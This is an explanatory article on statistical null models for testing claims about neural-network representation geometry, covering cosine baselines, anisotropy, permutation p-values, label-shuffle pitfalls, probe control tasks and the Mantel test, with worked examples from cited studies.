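# Choosing Null Models for Claims About Representation Geometry

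## What is a null model, and what does it test in claims about representation geometry?

A null model is a procedure for generating artificial datasets, called surrogates, that keep chosen properties of the real data but lack the effect of interest. A researcher measures the effect in the real data and in many surrogates, then counts how often the surrogates match or exceed the real result by chance. In the study of neural networks, researchers use null models to test claims about representation geometry, meaning the distances, angles and shapes that a network's internal vectors form.

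Those vectors have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and intuition about chance is poor in so many dimensions. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) gives the bell curve as an example. In one dimension most of its mass lies near the centre, but in many dimensions nearly all of it lies in a thin shell away from the centre. The paper also criticises interpretability research, the study of how trained networks produce their outputs, for often lacking concrete null and alternative outcomes.

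A well-known brain imaging study shows what can happen without a proper comparison with chance. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. They then tested each of 8,064 voxels (small blocks of the scanned volume) for a difference in signal between photographs and rest. Sixteen voxels passed a threshold of p < 0.001, several of them in a cluster inside the fish's brain cavity. About eight would be expected to pass by chance alone, and chance hits tend to cluster because smoothing the images, a routine step, makes neighbouring voxels vary together. The team then applied two standard corrections for the number of tests, one limiting the family-wise error rate (the probability of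 even one false positive in the whole set) and the other the false discovery rate (the expected share of false positives among the detections). No voxel passed under either correction, even with the limit relaxed to 25%.

So the error was uncorrected multiple comparisons. In the journal article that followed, Bennett and colleagues stated that the correction does not address other errors. These include circular selection, where a researcher picks voxels for their high correlation with something and then reports that same correlation, as well as slow drift in the signal and the resemblance between successive scans. Correcting for the number of tests also cannot fix a p-value computed from the wrong model of chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes a similar distinction for neural networks. A multiple-comparison correction removes the easy cases, but in the harder ones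 an effect is large compared with random guessing and unremarkable compared with the effect in a network with random weights.

### Activations, directions and the claims about them

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers the network computes for an input at a given layer. Researchers mostly compare two vectors u and v using cosine similarity, u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are orthogonal and −1 when they are opposite. The covariance of a set of activations is a table of how much each coordinate varies and how each pair of coordinates varies together. Its eigenvectors are the directions along which the activations vary independently of one another, and its eigenvalues are the variances along those directions. In real networks, the variance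 is very uneven across these directions, which is called anisotropy.

Three tools turn activations into directions with a meaning. A linear probe is a classifier or regression that predicts a property of the input, such as its sentiment, from a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. The weights define a direction. A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to the activations to change the model's behaviour. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

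With these tools researchers make four kinds of geometric claim:

- Two directions are orthogonal or aligned. Someone derives a direction for truthfulness and another for politeness, finds a cosine near zero, and concludes that the model keeps the two apart.
- Concepts form a shape, for instance a ring for the days of the week, or a simplex, in which every point is equally far from every other (a triangle, a tetrahedron and their higher-dimensional relatives).
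- A direction has special effects: pushing activations along it changes the output more than pushing them elsewhere.
- Two models share a geometry, in that concepts close together in one are close together in the other, or the leading directions of the two coincide.

Each claim contains a comparison, usually unstated. A cosine of 0.03 is small compared with something, and the null model says what.

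### The three choices that define a null

*Null models in network neuroscience* (Váša and Mišić, 2022) describes null models of brain wiring as preserving some properties while randomising others. A researcher has to choose which statistic to measure, which properties the surrogates preserve, and which they randomise.

The statistic is a number that should grow as the claimed effect gets stronger. A bad one can sink a test before any randomising begins, as Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, shows for simplex claims. Take K concept vectors, subtract their mean so that they sum to zero, and suppose they all have length r. The squared length of their sum is zero, and expanding it gives

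0 = K r² + K(K − 1) r² c,

where c is the mean cosine over all pairs. Hence c = −1/(K − 1), whatever the vectors are. For ten concepts that is −0.111. In a regular simplex every pair has exactly this cosine, and Abrahao had earlier read a mean close to it as evidence that a model arranges categories in a simplex. But ten random vectors, centred and of equal length, give the same mean. Every surrogate would tie with the real data. How widely the individual cosines scatter around the mean is informative; the mean is not.

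*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) makes the other two choices twice, using activations from eight experimental conditions. One of its statistics is how accurately a linear classifier separates one group of conditions from another. For that statistic, the null shuffles the class labels. This preserves the activations, including their covariance within each condition, and removes only the link between points and labels. Two further statistics measure whether a distinction looks the same across contexts, for example whether a classifier trained on some conditions works on others. For these, the null reorders the coordinates of the activations, using a different random order for each condition. This preserves the distances between points within a condition, because all its points are reordered in the same way, but removes the correspondence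 between conditions. It also removes any offset the conditions had in common, which matters when interpreting the result.

### Rejecting a null rejects only that null

When the value measured on the real data exceeds the surrogate values, the researcher may conclude that the data did not come from the procedure that generated the surrogates. Any property of the data that the procedure did not preserve could explain the difference.

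*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) measures how far models from different families overlap in the top six directions in which their next-word probabilities can shift. These vectors come from the models' outputs, but the same logic applies to activations. The overlap was 0.698, compared with 0.025 after a random shuffle of the words. The shuffle also removes any match in the sizes of the shifts, which matters because some words shift a great deal in every model and others hardly at all. A stricter null keeps the size of each word's shift and randomises only the directions, and its overlap was 0.636. That leaves an excess of 0.063, or 9% of the total, and the 95% interval for this excess runs from 0.056 to 0.070.

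The real overlap exceeds both nulls. Exceeding the word-shuffle null means that the models agree on something about individual words, while exceeding the stricter null means that they agree on more than how far each word moves. Only roughly a tenth of the overlap supports a claim of shared directions, and the word shuffle alone would not have revealed this.

Abrahao reports an even steeper fall for shapes. The study first used k-means, which divides points into compact clusters, to group the average activations for different next words. By some measures, the resulting categories were hundreds of times further apart than those in a shuffled partition of the same points. But k-means finds compact groups in almost any cloud of points, and a shuffled partition has none, so the comparison partly measures the algorithm. Abrahao then ran the same procedure on Gaussian clouds with the same covariance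 as the real data but no linguistic content. Compared with the clusters found in those clouds, the excess shrank to a factor between 1.1 and 1.75.

The claim that a direction has special effects faces the same difficulty. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying that an expert favoured a particular wrong option. This cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models. Eftekharizadeh then tested whether the models' later explanations of their answers drew on the cue. In the strongest case, a direction fitted to the activations recovered the cue almost perfectly (R² of 0.95), and intervening along it had a larger effect than intervening along a random direction of matched geometry in all three repetitions. But when Eftekharizadeh applied the same fitting procedure to scrambled cue labels,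 the resulting direction reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect, even though it carried no information about the real cue. The random direction had controlled for geometry but not for the fitting procedure's contribution to the effect.

Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, uses the term "strawman" for a null that omits well-known features of the data, and estimates that tests against such nulls affected more than three thousand studies in that field over a decade. A new feature that merely restates a known one will almost always appear significant against a null that omits the known one. Rubinov proposes building surrogates that match everything already established and are otherwise as random as possible.

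Matching the null's covariance to the data is sound advice, but the resulting null contains part of the effect under test, because real categories spread activations out along certain directions and that spread enters the covariance. Abrahao therefore treats the factor of 1.1 to 1.75 as a lower bound on learned structure. Failing to beat a strict null is weak evidence that an effect is absent. Eftekharizadeh allows only the verdict "not established", since the cue might act through a different set of directions or in a nonlinear way that the intervention could not reach.

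### The permutation p-value

Suppose the null model is settled and the researcher generates B surrogates. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of surrogates at least as extreme as the observed value) / (B + 1).

If 4 of 999 surrogates are at least as extreme as the real data, then p = (1 + 4) / (999 + 1) = 0.005. Under the null hypothesis, the real value is one more draw from the distribution that produced the surrogates, so it is equally likely to hold any rank among the 1,000 values. The chance that it ranks in the top five is therefore 5 in 1,000.

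Many published analyses leave out the added ones and report 4/999. Phipson and Smyth (2010) show in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* that this produces too many false positives. With 20 surrogates and a 5% threshold, an analysis that omits the ones declares an effect when at most one surrogate matches the real value, which happens 2 times in 21 (9.5%) under the null. The problem gets worse with more tests. In their example, a laboratory compares 30,000 genes using 1,000 permutations each, and no gene truly differs between the groups. About 30 genes will have a p-value of exactly zero, which remains significant after any correction for multiple comparisons. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) supplies the proofs and notes that counting the unshuffled data as one of the permutations gives the formula with the added ones.

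The smallest p-value the formula can return is 1/(B + 1), about 0.048 for 20 surrogates. That is small enough for one test at the 5% level but too large for a search over many. A researcher who tries 1,000 combinations of layer and direction, and divides the threshold by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction), needs p ≤ 0.00005, which requires at least 19,999 surrogates for each combination. A small p-value also doesn't measure the size of an effect. In Picozzi's comparison, the excess over the stricter null is clearly distinguishable from zero but is only 0.063.

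### False positives, power and exchangeability

The false positive rate of a test is how often it finds an effect when none exists. A sound test at the 5% level keeps this rate at or below 5%. Power is the probability that the test detects an effect that exists. With nine surrogates, the p-value cannot fall below 0.1, so a test at the 5% level can never find an effect, and its false positive rate and power are both zero.

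The guarantee on false positives depends on exchangeability. Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014), in *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, define this as the condition that rearranging the data leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged. It is a little weaker than independence, because observations that all correlate equally with one another and have equal variances can still be exchangeable. Exchangeability fails when some observations resemble each other more than others do, as successive brain scans of one person do. It also fails when another variable also affects the data. For example, if age affects a brain measurement, shuffling the labels "male" and "female" across people of different ages is invalid even if sex makes no difference.

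Sometimes a shuffle can preserve the structure of the dependence between observations. *Multi-level block permutation* (2015) describes two ways to do this, either shuffling observations only within blocks or shuffling whole blocks while keeping each one intact. Tokens from the same document are a natural choice for a block.

Simulated surrogates, such as random vectors with the covariance of real activations, must meet a similar requirement. If the null hypothesis holds, the real data must look like another draw from the simulation in every respect that affects the statistic. Picozzi found activations up to about 15 times the median length. Gaussian surrogates with a matching covariance will rarely contain such outliers, so a test using a statistic sensitive to them can reject the null for that reason alone.

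## Why do isotropic random vectors make ordinary directions look special?

The simplest surrogate for a direction in a network is an isotropic random vector, one that is equally likely to point in any direction. A researcher makes one by drawing each of its d coordinates independently from the same bell curve centered at zero. These vectors are easy to generate, and the cosines between them follow a known distribution. Real activations, by contrast, vary much more along some directions than others and share an offset from the origin. Either difference can make unrelated vectors look related.

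### How far chance cosines stray from zero

We can scale two independent isotropic vectors to length 1 and rotate the axes so that the first is (1, 0, …, 0) without changing the cosine between them. The cosine is then the first coordinate of the second vector. Its mean is 0 because any value is as likely as its negative. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1 and have the same distribution, so each has mean 1/d. The variance of the cosine is therefore 1/d, and its standard deviation is 1/√d.

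With d = 4,096, a common width for mid-sized language models, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016, and 95% of random pairs have cosines between −0.031 and 0.031. Some researchers use this formula to test significance. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) applies it to text embeddings (vectors that summarise a passage) with 768 coordinates, and uses a threshold of three standard deviations, a cosine of about 0.108. That threshold is right for isotropic vectors but too low for embeddings whose variance is uneven across directions.

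To see by how much, let the vectors have mean zero and covariance S, with eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d, and use the eigenvectors as axes. The dot product of two independent vectors u and v is the sum of the terms uᵢvᵢ. Each term has mean zero and variance λᵢ², and the terms are uncorrelated, so the variance of the dot product is Σλᵢ². This equals tr(S²), where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The squared length of each vector averages Σλᵢ = tr(S) and, if no single eigenvalue dominates, stays fairly close to that average. Dividing the dot product by the two lengths gives

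standard deviation of the cosine ≈ √tr(S²) / tr(S).

The square of this quantity, turned upside down, is the effective dimension, also known as the participation ratio:

effective dimension = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) describes the effective dimension as the number of equally active dimensions that would match the spectrum. It equals d when all the eigenvalues are equal and 1 when all the variance lies along a single line. The chance spread of a cosine is about 1/√(effective dimension), which is the isotropic formula with the effective dimension in place of d.

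In *On the distribution of cosine similarity with application to biology*, Smith, Ortmann and colleagues (2023) derived this result for data on how cells respond to drugs. They also showed that, for vectors with mean zero, the spread of cosines is smallest when all the eigenvalues are equal. For such vectors, the isotropic null therefore understates the spread of chance cosines whenever the variance is uneven.

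### A cosine of 0.2

A few high-variance directions can bring the effective dimension far below d. If 13 of 4,096 directions share half the variance equally and the other 4,083 share the rest equally, the effective dimension is about 52.

Suppose the activations have an effective dimension of about 50, and a researcher finds a cosine of 0.2 between two concept directions. Under the isotropic null, the standard deviation is 0.0156, so this cosine is 12.8 standard deviations from zero and a value this large would occur by chance less than once in 10³⁶ tries. A covariance-matched null, which draws random vectors with the same covariance as the activations, has a standard deviation of 1/√50 = 0.141. Under this null, the cosine is only 1.4 standard deviations from zero, and about 16% of unrelated pairs would have a cosine at least this large in magnitude. Significance at the 5% level requires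 a cosine of about 0.28. A researcher who kept the isotropic threshold of 0.031 would declare roughly 83% of unrelated pairs significant.

These percentages assume the cosines follow a bell curve, which is only approximately true. For Gaussian vectors with an effective dimension of 50, the squared length varies by about 20% around its average, so the approximation is adequate. When one eigenvalue dominates, the approximation fails because the cosines cluster near −1 and 1, and counting standard deviations means little. Simulating the vectors and taking the threshold from their cosines is then safer.

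Averaging over more examples does not narrow the spread of cosines between unrelated directions. Many concept directions are differences between two averages, such as the mean activation on true sentences minus the mean on false ones. If the labels are unrelated to the activations, each average over n independent examples has covariance S/n, where S is the covariance of a single activation. Dividing by n shrinks every eigenvalue by the same factor, so the effective dimension does not change. Using a thousand examples per class makes the difference vector shorter, but two unrelated difference vectors have the same spread of cosines as two single activations.

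Each layer of a transformer, the design behind most language models, adds a vector to a running total called the residual stream. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, where these vectors have 4,096 coordinates, and in several other models, the vectors that neighbouring layers add have an average cosine of about −0.2. The team interprets this as each layer partly undoing the work of the one before, and counts any cosine below −0.1 as a correction. Under the isotropic null, −0.1 is about six standard deviations from the mean. But the layers' outputs are uneven, with 500 to 800 directions holding 80% of the variance. The team therefore also paired one layer's output on one token with the next layer's output on a different token. These cosines had a mean of −0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.033, about what isotropic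 vectors in 940 dimensions would give, which puts −0.1 about three standard deviations from the mean.

The main finding survives, since a cosine of −0.2 is still about six standard deviations from the mean, compared with 12.8 under the isotropic null. Patrawala and colleagues point out that both nulls treat neighbouring layers as independent, although each layer's input includes the previous layer's output. Rejecting both nulls therefore cannot show that the model learned the pattern. To test whether the pattern is learned, they examined saved checkpoints of another model, OLMo 7B. The pattern was absent 5% of the way through training and had begun to appear by 21%.

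Comparisons of weight matrices need a similar adjustment. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares pairs of matrices using a version of cosine similarity, on which random Gaussian matrices score 0.1427 on average. For its data-weighted version of the measure, the study first multiplies the random matrices by the principal directions of real activations, scaled by the variation along each. It does this because even unrelated matrices may overlap more when the data occupy few directions.

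### The common offset

So far the vectors have had mean zero. Activations usually do not. Write two unrelated activations as m + a and m + b, where m is the mean activation and a and b are independent deviations from it with covariance S. Their dot product is |m|² + m·a + m·b + a·b. The last three terms average zero, which leaves |m|². The squared length of each activation averages |m|² + tr(S). Hence

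expected cosine ≈ |m|² / (|m|² + tr(S)).

If the offset is three times as long as a typical deviation, so that |m|² = 9 tr(S), two independently drawn activations have an expected cosine of 0.9. An expected cosine of 0.99 requires an offset about ten times as long as a typical deviation.

*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) measures the offset at each layer by the average cosine over 10,000 random pairs and by the ratio of the mean activation's length to the mean length of the activations. When the activations have similar lengths, the average cosine is roughly the square of this ratio, so a ratio of 0.95 corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.9.

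A large offset also narrows the spread of cosines. *Lost in State Space* (2026) compared the final internal states that ten sentences on unrelated topics produced in Mamba, a non-transformer language model. The average cosine was 0.9999, with a standard deviation of 0.00004, so a pair with a cosine of 0.99 would be exceptionally dissimilar by comparison. The same model's outputs, averaged over the tokens of each sentence, had a mean cosine of 0.453 and a standard deviation of 0.328. The offset thus depends on which vectors a researcher extracts, and a figure measured in one part of a model can't be assumed to hold in another.

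Mean-centring subtracts m from every activation, which removes the offset and makes the expected cosine of two unrelated activations zero. Differences between two averages need no centring, because m cancels in the subtraction. Centring does not change the covariance or the effective dimension. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) recounts the criticism that the average random cosine is zero for any data with mean zero, whatever their shape, and so cannot measure how evenly the data spread. For example, a centred cloud shaped like a needle has an average cosine of zero, even though every individual cosine is close to −1 or 1.

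The effective dimension also needs centred data. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which examines how similar language models' outputs are, subtracts the mean before computing the effective dimension because the mean direction dominates the uncentred spectrum. With an expected cosine of 0.9, the effective dimension of uncentred data would be below 1.3 for any covariance.

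### How uneven are real activations?

Researchers noticed the offset first. In 2019 Kawin Ethayarajh reported that randomly chosen words have very similar vectors in early transformers such as BERT and GPT-2. In GPT-2's final layer, the vectors for almost any two words were nearly parallel, and researchers came to describe them as lying in a "narrow cone". *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) later reported that average cosines in transformers for several kinds of data, not only text, were far above the 95th percentile for isotropic vectors. The isotropic null was appropriate there because the hypothesis being tested was isotropy itself.

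Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced the cone to a few coordinates. A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so they averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens. Between one and five "rogue dimensions" dominated the average cosine in the later layers of all four transformers they tested. In the most extreme case, a 2019 model called XLNet, one of 768 coordinates accounted for over 99% of the average cosine in two layers. In XLNet's final layer, that coordinate had a mean of 180, while the others averaged −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

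The rogue dimensions varied a great deal as well as having large values, so they changed how pairs ranked by cosine. A large constant coordinate would have raised every cosine by a similar amount and left the ranking unchanged. When Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the top coordinate from XLNet's last layer and recomputed the cosines, the new values explained only 2.8% of the variance in the old ones. Yet setting rogue coordinates to zero did not change the models' predictions in proportion to those coordinates' contribution to the cosine. Timkey and van Schijndel recommended standardisation, which subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation. This handles rogue coordinates well but leaves correlations between coordinates in place; whitening would remove those too.

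Newer models show the same two features, but the size of one doesn't reliably predict the size of the other. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) measured 21 models from five families on sentences in ten languages. The average cosine between random pairs ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 across models. It reached 0.99 in both OPT-6.7B, an older and mostly English model, and the more recent Qwen3-8B. But at the layer where each model's languages overlapped most, it took 3,477 principal components to capture 98% of the variance in OPT and only 2 in Qwen3. Centring would bring both average cosines to about zero, but it would leave Qwen3 with an effective dimension of about 2 at most, so cosines between unrelated activations would be scattered over nearly the whole range from −1 to 1.

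When effective dimension is low, the directions with little variance can still carry information. In the layers where two components held nearly all the variance, Holmström and colleagues could not identify the language of the input from those two components, but a linear probe on the remaining directions identified it with 96 to 99% accuracy. Effective dimension describes the variance that governs chance cosines, not the information in the representation.

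A figure as low as 2 may also be due in large part to a few unusual tokens. According to *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026), the norm at the first position in Llama 3.1 8B peaks at 310 times the ordinary level. If one token in a thousand has a norm that large, it contributes about 99% of the total squared norm. Dropping the special token at the start of the text moved the study's own geometric measure for this model from 24% below its reference value to 41% below. For Gemma 3 12B, every change of this kind moved the measure from above the reference to below it. A comparison between data and a null model must therefore handle such tokens the same way in both.

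Other studies point to effective dimensions above 2 but still far below the width of the model. Zang, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Compression Hacking*, plotted the eigenvalues for Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and OPT models and found a few leading components that decay exponentially, followed by a long, almost flat tail. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, examined 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Guda first removed the direction of the predicted token and two small groups of high-variance directions, then used the participation ratio to choose how many of the thousands of remaining directions to keep. This gave 28 to 64 directions on one set of prompts, 33 to 51 on a second and 28 to 47 on a third. The value of 50 in the worked example is therefore realistic, and perhaps too high, since removing the strongest directions first tends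 to raise the participation ratio. Because n activations can never yield an effective dimension above n − 1, small or repetitive prompt sets lower the estimate.

There is no standard value to look up. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small models and computed a related measure, the effective rank, for the matrix that converts final activations into word scores. It rose with larger batches and fell when weight decay, which keeps weights small during training, was weaker. Final-layer activations changed much less. Researchers still dispute what causes anisotropy, and the candidates include rare words, the attention mechanism and the optimiser. Measuring the covariance on the same model, layer and kind of text as the claim matters more for choosing a null than knowing the cause.

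### When the claim is that two directions are orthogonal

The errors above involve cosines that look too large, whereas claims of orthogonality go wrong because small cosines are expected by chance. In 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.03 between a truthfulness direction and a politeness direction is no smaller than expected for two isotropic random vectors, since about 95% of random pairs have cosines closer to zero.

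Random low-dimensional subspaces of a high-dimensional space are also nearly orthogonal. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) computed a mean angle of 88.7 degrees between such subspaces in a residual stream with about 4,000 dimensions. A measured angle of 88 or 89 degrees therefore justifies calling two subspaces nearly orthogonal, but it isn't evidence that training pushed them apart.

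Evidence of that kind requires cosines closer to zero than isotropic random vectors produce. In 4,096 dimensions, a single pair would need a cosine within about 0.001 of zero to be significant at the 5% level. Testing a large set of pairs is more practical. The average absolute cosine between concept directions would then have to be reliably below the isotropic average of about 0.0125.

For a claim that directions are unusually orthogonal, the covariance-matched null is easier to beat than the isotropic one. With an effective dimension of 50, its average absolute cosine is about 0.11, so a set of directions averaging 0.0125 would look strikingly orthogonal by comparison. But isotropic random vectors would pass this test equally well. Passing would show only that the directions don't concentrate in the high-variance part of the space as random activations do. Some methods of deriving directions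 could produce this result by themselves, such as one that rescales the activations to even out their variance before fitting.

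## When does shuffling the labels give a misleading p-value?

A label shuffle avoids the problem with isotropic vectors because it keeps the real activations, including their common offset and their few high-variance directions, and reassigns only the labels. If a statistic is large only because of the offset or those directions, it will be about as large with shuffled labels.

Shuffling the labels can give a misleading p-value when the samples are not exchangeable. Prompts often share a template, tokens often come from the same document, and neighbouring tokens resemble each other. Shuffling also removes every association between labels and activations, including those due to word frequency, length or topic, so a significant result may have little to do with the concept.

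### A thousand prompts from 20 templates

Suppose a researcher has 20 sentence templates, ten polite and ten rude, and fills in each one with 50 different names. This gives 1,000 prompts, and all prompts from the same template have the same label. The researcher projects the activations onto a direction chosen in advance and correlates the projections with the labels. Politeness doesn't affect the projections, but the wording of each template does, so the projections of two prompts from the same template have a correlation of 0.5.

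Take the average projection over the m prompts of one template. If each prompt has variance σ² and each pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

(σ²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Survey statisticians call the factor on the right the design effect. Here it is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5, so the 1,000 prompts give about as much information as 1,000/25.5 ≈ 39 independent ones.

An ordinary label shuffle spreads both labels over every template, so the template effects largely cancel. The shuffled correlations have a standard deviation of about 1/√1,000, or 0.032. But each template has only one real label, and the ten polite templates may have higher projections than the ten rude ones by chance. The true standard deviation of the chance correlation is therefore 0.16, which is √25.5, or about five, times larger. The shuffle's 5% threshold is 0.062, and about 70% of meaningless labels assigned by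 template would pass it.

Adding more names to each template makes the p-value more misleading. With 500 prompts per template, the standard deviation of the shuffled correlations falls to 0.01 while the true standard deviation stays near 0.16, and the false positive rate rises to about 90%. Adding templates reduces the true standard deviation, but with 50 prompts per template, shuffling still underestimates it by a factor of five.

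Linear probes have the same problem, but more severely. If prompts from every template appear in both the training and the test set, a probe with thousands of coordinates can learn to recognise the 20 templates and then predict any label that is constant within each template, even an arbitrary one. When the labels are shuffled prompt by prompt, recognising the template no longer helps, and accuracy drops to around 50%. Holding out whole templates for testing prevents this memorisation.

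### Shuffling whole groups, within groups or along a sequence

When the label is constant within each template, the researcher can shuffle the 20 template labels and give all 50 prompts their template's new label. The surrogates then have the correct standard deviation of 0.16. This method assumes the templates are exchangeable, which requires similar sizes and variability. If sizes differ, the researcher can swap labels only between templates of equal size. The method also requires enough templates. Ten polite and ten rude templates allow 184,756 arrangements, but three of each allow only 20, in which case a one-sided p-value can't fall below 0.05.

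If the label varies within each template, as when each has 25 true and 25 false completions, the researcher should shuffle labels only within templates. This assumes that prompts from the same template are exchangeable. An unrestricted shuffle would be too conservative. The template effects cancel in the real comparison, so its standard deviation is 0.022, but the unrestricted shuffle gives 0.032. The test would then have a false positive rate of about 0.6% and would miss some real effects. Within-template shuffling doesn't work for the polite and rude templates, because every surrogate would be identical to the real data.

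Labels on tokens in a text need a shuffle that preserves local order. Suppose the label marks whether a token is inside a quotation. Both the label and the activations tend to stay similar from one token to the next. In a block shuffle, the researcher cuts the label sequence into blocks and puts the blocks in random order, leaving the activations in place. The method assumes that the blocks are nearly independent, so they should be much longer than the stretch over which tokens resemble each other, but longer blocks allow fewer possible arrangements.

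A circular shift moves every label by the same random number of positions, wrapping labels that pass the end of the text around to the beginning. This preserves the order of the labels except where the end of the original sequence meets its beginning. A text of 1,000 tokens has 999 possible shifts, but shifts that differ by only a few positions give almost the same result. If tokens resemble each other up to about 50 positions apart, there are only about 20 effectively different shifts, so it is better to combine many documents and shift each one independently. The method assumes stationarity, meaning that the statistical behaviour of labels and activations does not depend on position. The very large activations at the first position of a text violate this assumption, so the researcher should drop them before shifting.

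### Rejections caused by frequency, length or topic

Even with exchangeable samples, a label shuffle tests only the hypothesis of no association. Suppose word frequency has a correlation of 0.5 with the label and 0.4 with the projected activations, and the label is related to the activations only through frequency. The expected correlation between label and activations is then 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. With 1,000 words, that is more than six standard deviations from zero under the shuffle. The association is real, but it comes from word frequency rather than the concept.

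*The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) is about a confound of this kind. People picked the odd word out, and the study compared the resulting arrangement of words with those in several language models. It traced the agreement between people and models to concreteness, which separates "table" from "justice". Shuffling the words could have shown that the two arrangements agree, but not that concreteness explains the agreement.

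Differences between models can also confound the test. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* compares sessions in which a model worked out a hidden rule with sessions in which it did not. The study shuffles whole sessions, which is sensible because the trials in a session share one continuous text. But larger models worked out the rule more often (the correlation with log model size was 0.83), and their activations also separated the task's two contexts better. If the shuffle mixes sessions from different models, model size alone could produce a small p-value. Shuffling only within each model would rule this out.

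When the confounding variable is a number, such as frequency or length, the researcher can use a method that David Freedman and David Lane proposed in 1983:

1. Regress the activations on the confounding variables alone, and save the fitted values and the residuals.
2. Shuffle the residuals across samples and add them to the fitted values to make surrogate activations. Each sample's residual vector moves as a unit, which keeps the correlations between coordinates.
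3. Regress the surrogate activations on the label and the confounding variables together, and record the test statistic for the label.
4. Repeat many times and compare the results with the statistic from the real activations.

The label and the surrogate activations both keep their real relationships to frequency and length, and only the remaining link between label and activations disappears. The method assumes that the residuals are exchangeable and that the regression has the right form. If frequency has a curved effect, for example, a straight-line fit will leave some of it in the residuals. The p-values are approximate because the regression only estimates the effects of the confounding variables, but the approximation improves with sample size. If the prompts also share templates, shuffling the residuals requires one of the group shuffles described above.

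A simpler option is to shuffle labels only among words of similar frequency and length. This requires no assumption about the shape of their effect, but some differences in frequency and length remain within each group. Neither method can adjust for unmeasured variables.

### Control tasks for probes

By the late 2010s, researchers had trained many probes that accurately predicted parts of speech and grammatical relations from a language model's activations. It was unclear how much of this accuracy reflected the activations and how much came from the probe learning the task itself. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to separate the two. For part-of-speech tagging, they drew a random tag for each distinct word and used it wherever that word appeared. A probe can succeed at this task only by memorising each word's tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real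 task minus accuracy on the control task.

A control task in effect randomises tags by group, with each distinct word as a group. Shuffling the tags token by token would give the same word different tags in different places, so a probe couldn't learn them by memorising words. A probe trained on nearly any real tagging task would beat that baseline.

Measuring selectivity changed some conclusions. Hewitt and Liang found that probes with a hidden layer could do well on both tasks, so these probes' high accuracy on real tags was weak evidence about the activations. Linear probes were almost as accurate on the real task and much more selective. In ELMo, an early language model, probes on the first layer tagged slightly more accurately than probes on the second, but were less selective.

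Others questioned whether a probe should be selective at all. In 2020 Tiago Pimentel and colleagues argued that anyone measuring how much information activations contain should use the most accurate probe available, however complex. That year Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, including the bits needed to learn the probe. Memorising random tags takes extra bits, so this measure penalises it directly.

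A selective probe still doesn't show that the model uses the information. Eftekharizadeh applied the same idea to interventions by fitting control directions to scrambled labels. (For a steering vector averaged from paired differences, the equivalent is to flip the sign of each difference at random.) Two directions of the same length can still change the activations by different amounts, so Eftekharizadeh also measured the size of each change. In one model, an intervention beat its control on one outcome measure, but the changes differed in size, which could also explain the result.

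### Representational similarity analysis uses the Mantel test

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems, such as a brain region and a network layer, without matching their coordinates. For each system, the researcher measures the dissimilarity between every pair of stimuli and arranges the values in a matrix. The statistic is the correlation between the two matrices. To test it, the researcher shuffles the stimuli in one matrix, moving rows and columns together, and recomputes the correlation.

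This is the Mantel test, which Nathan Mantel introduced in 1967 to detect clusters of cancer cases in space and time. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* uses that name for its RSA test, but many RSA studies do not. Mantel's statistic was the sum of the products of corresponding distances in the two matrices. Reordering a matrix leaves its mean and standard deviation unchanged, so a larger sum always means a larger correlation, and both statistics give the same p-value. The same is true of the rank correlation if the sum uses ranks instead of distances.

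The shuffle has to reorder rows and columns together because the matrix entries depend on one another. With n stimuli there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and one unusual stimulus affects n − 1 of them. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), which compares neurons in monkey visual cortex with image and text embeddings, avoids shuffling single entries because that would destroy the matrix structure and make the null implausibly easy to reject.

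A joint reordering still assumes that the stimuli are exchangeable. *Margin-Regularized Structured Semantic Alignment for Brain-Language Correspondence* (2026) compares magnetic recordings of brain activity with text embeddings and attributes its narrow null distribution to the large sample. The sample size is a good explanation if the samples are exchangeable, but the shuffled correlations in the template example also had a narrow distribution.

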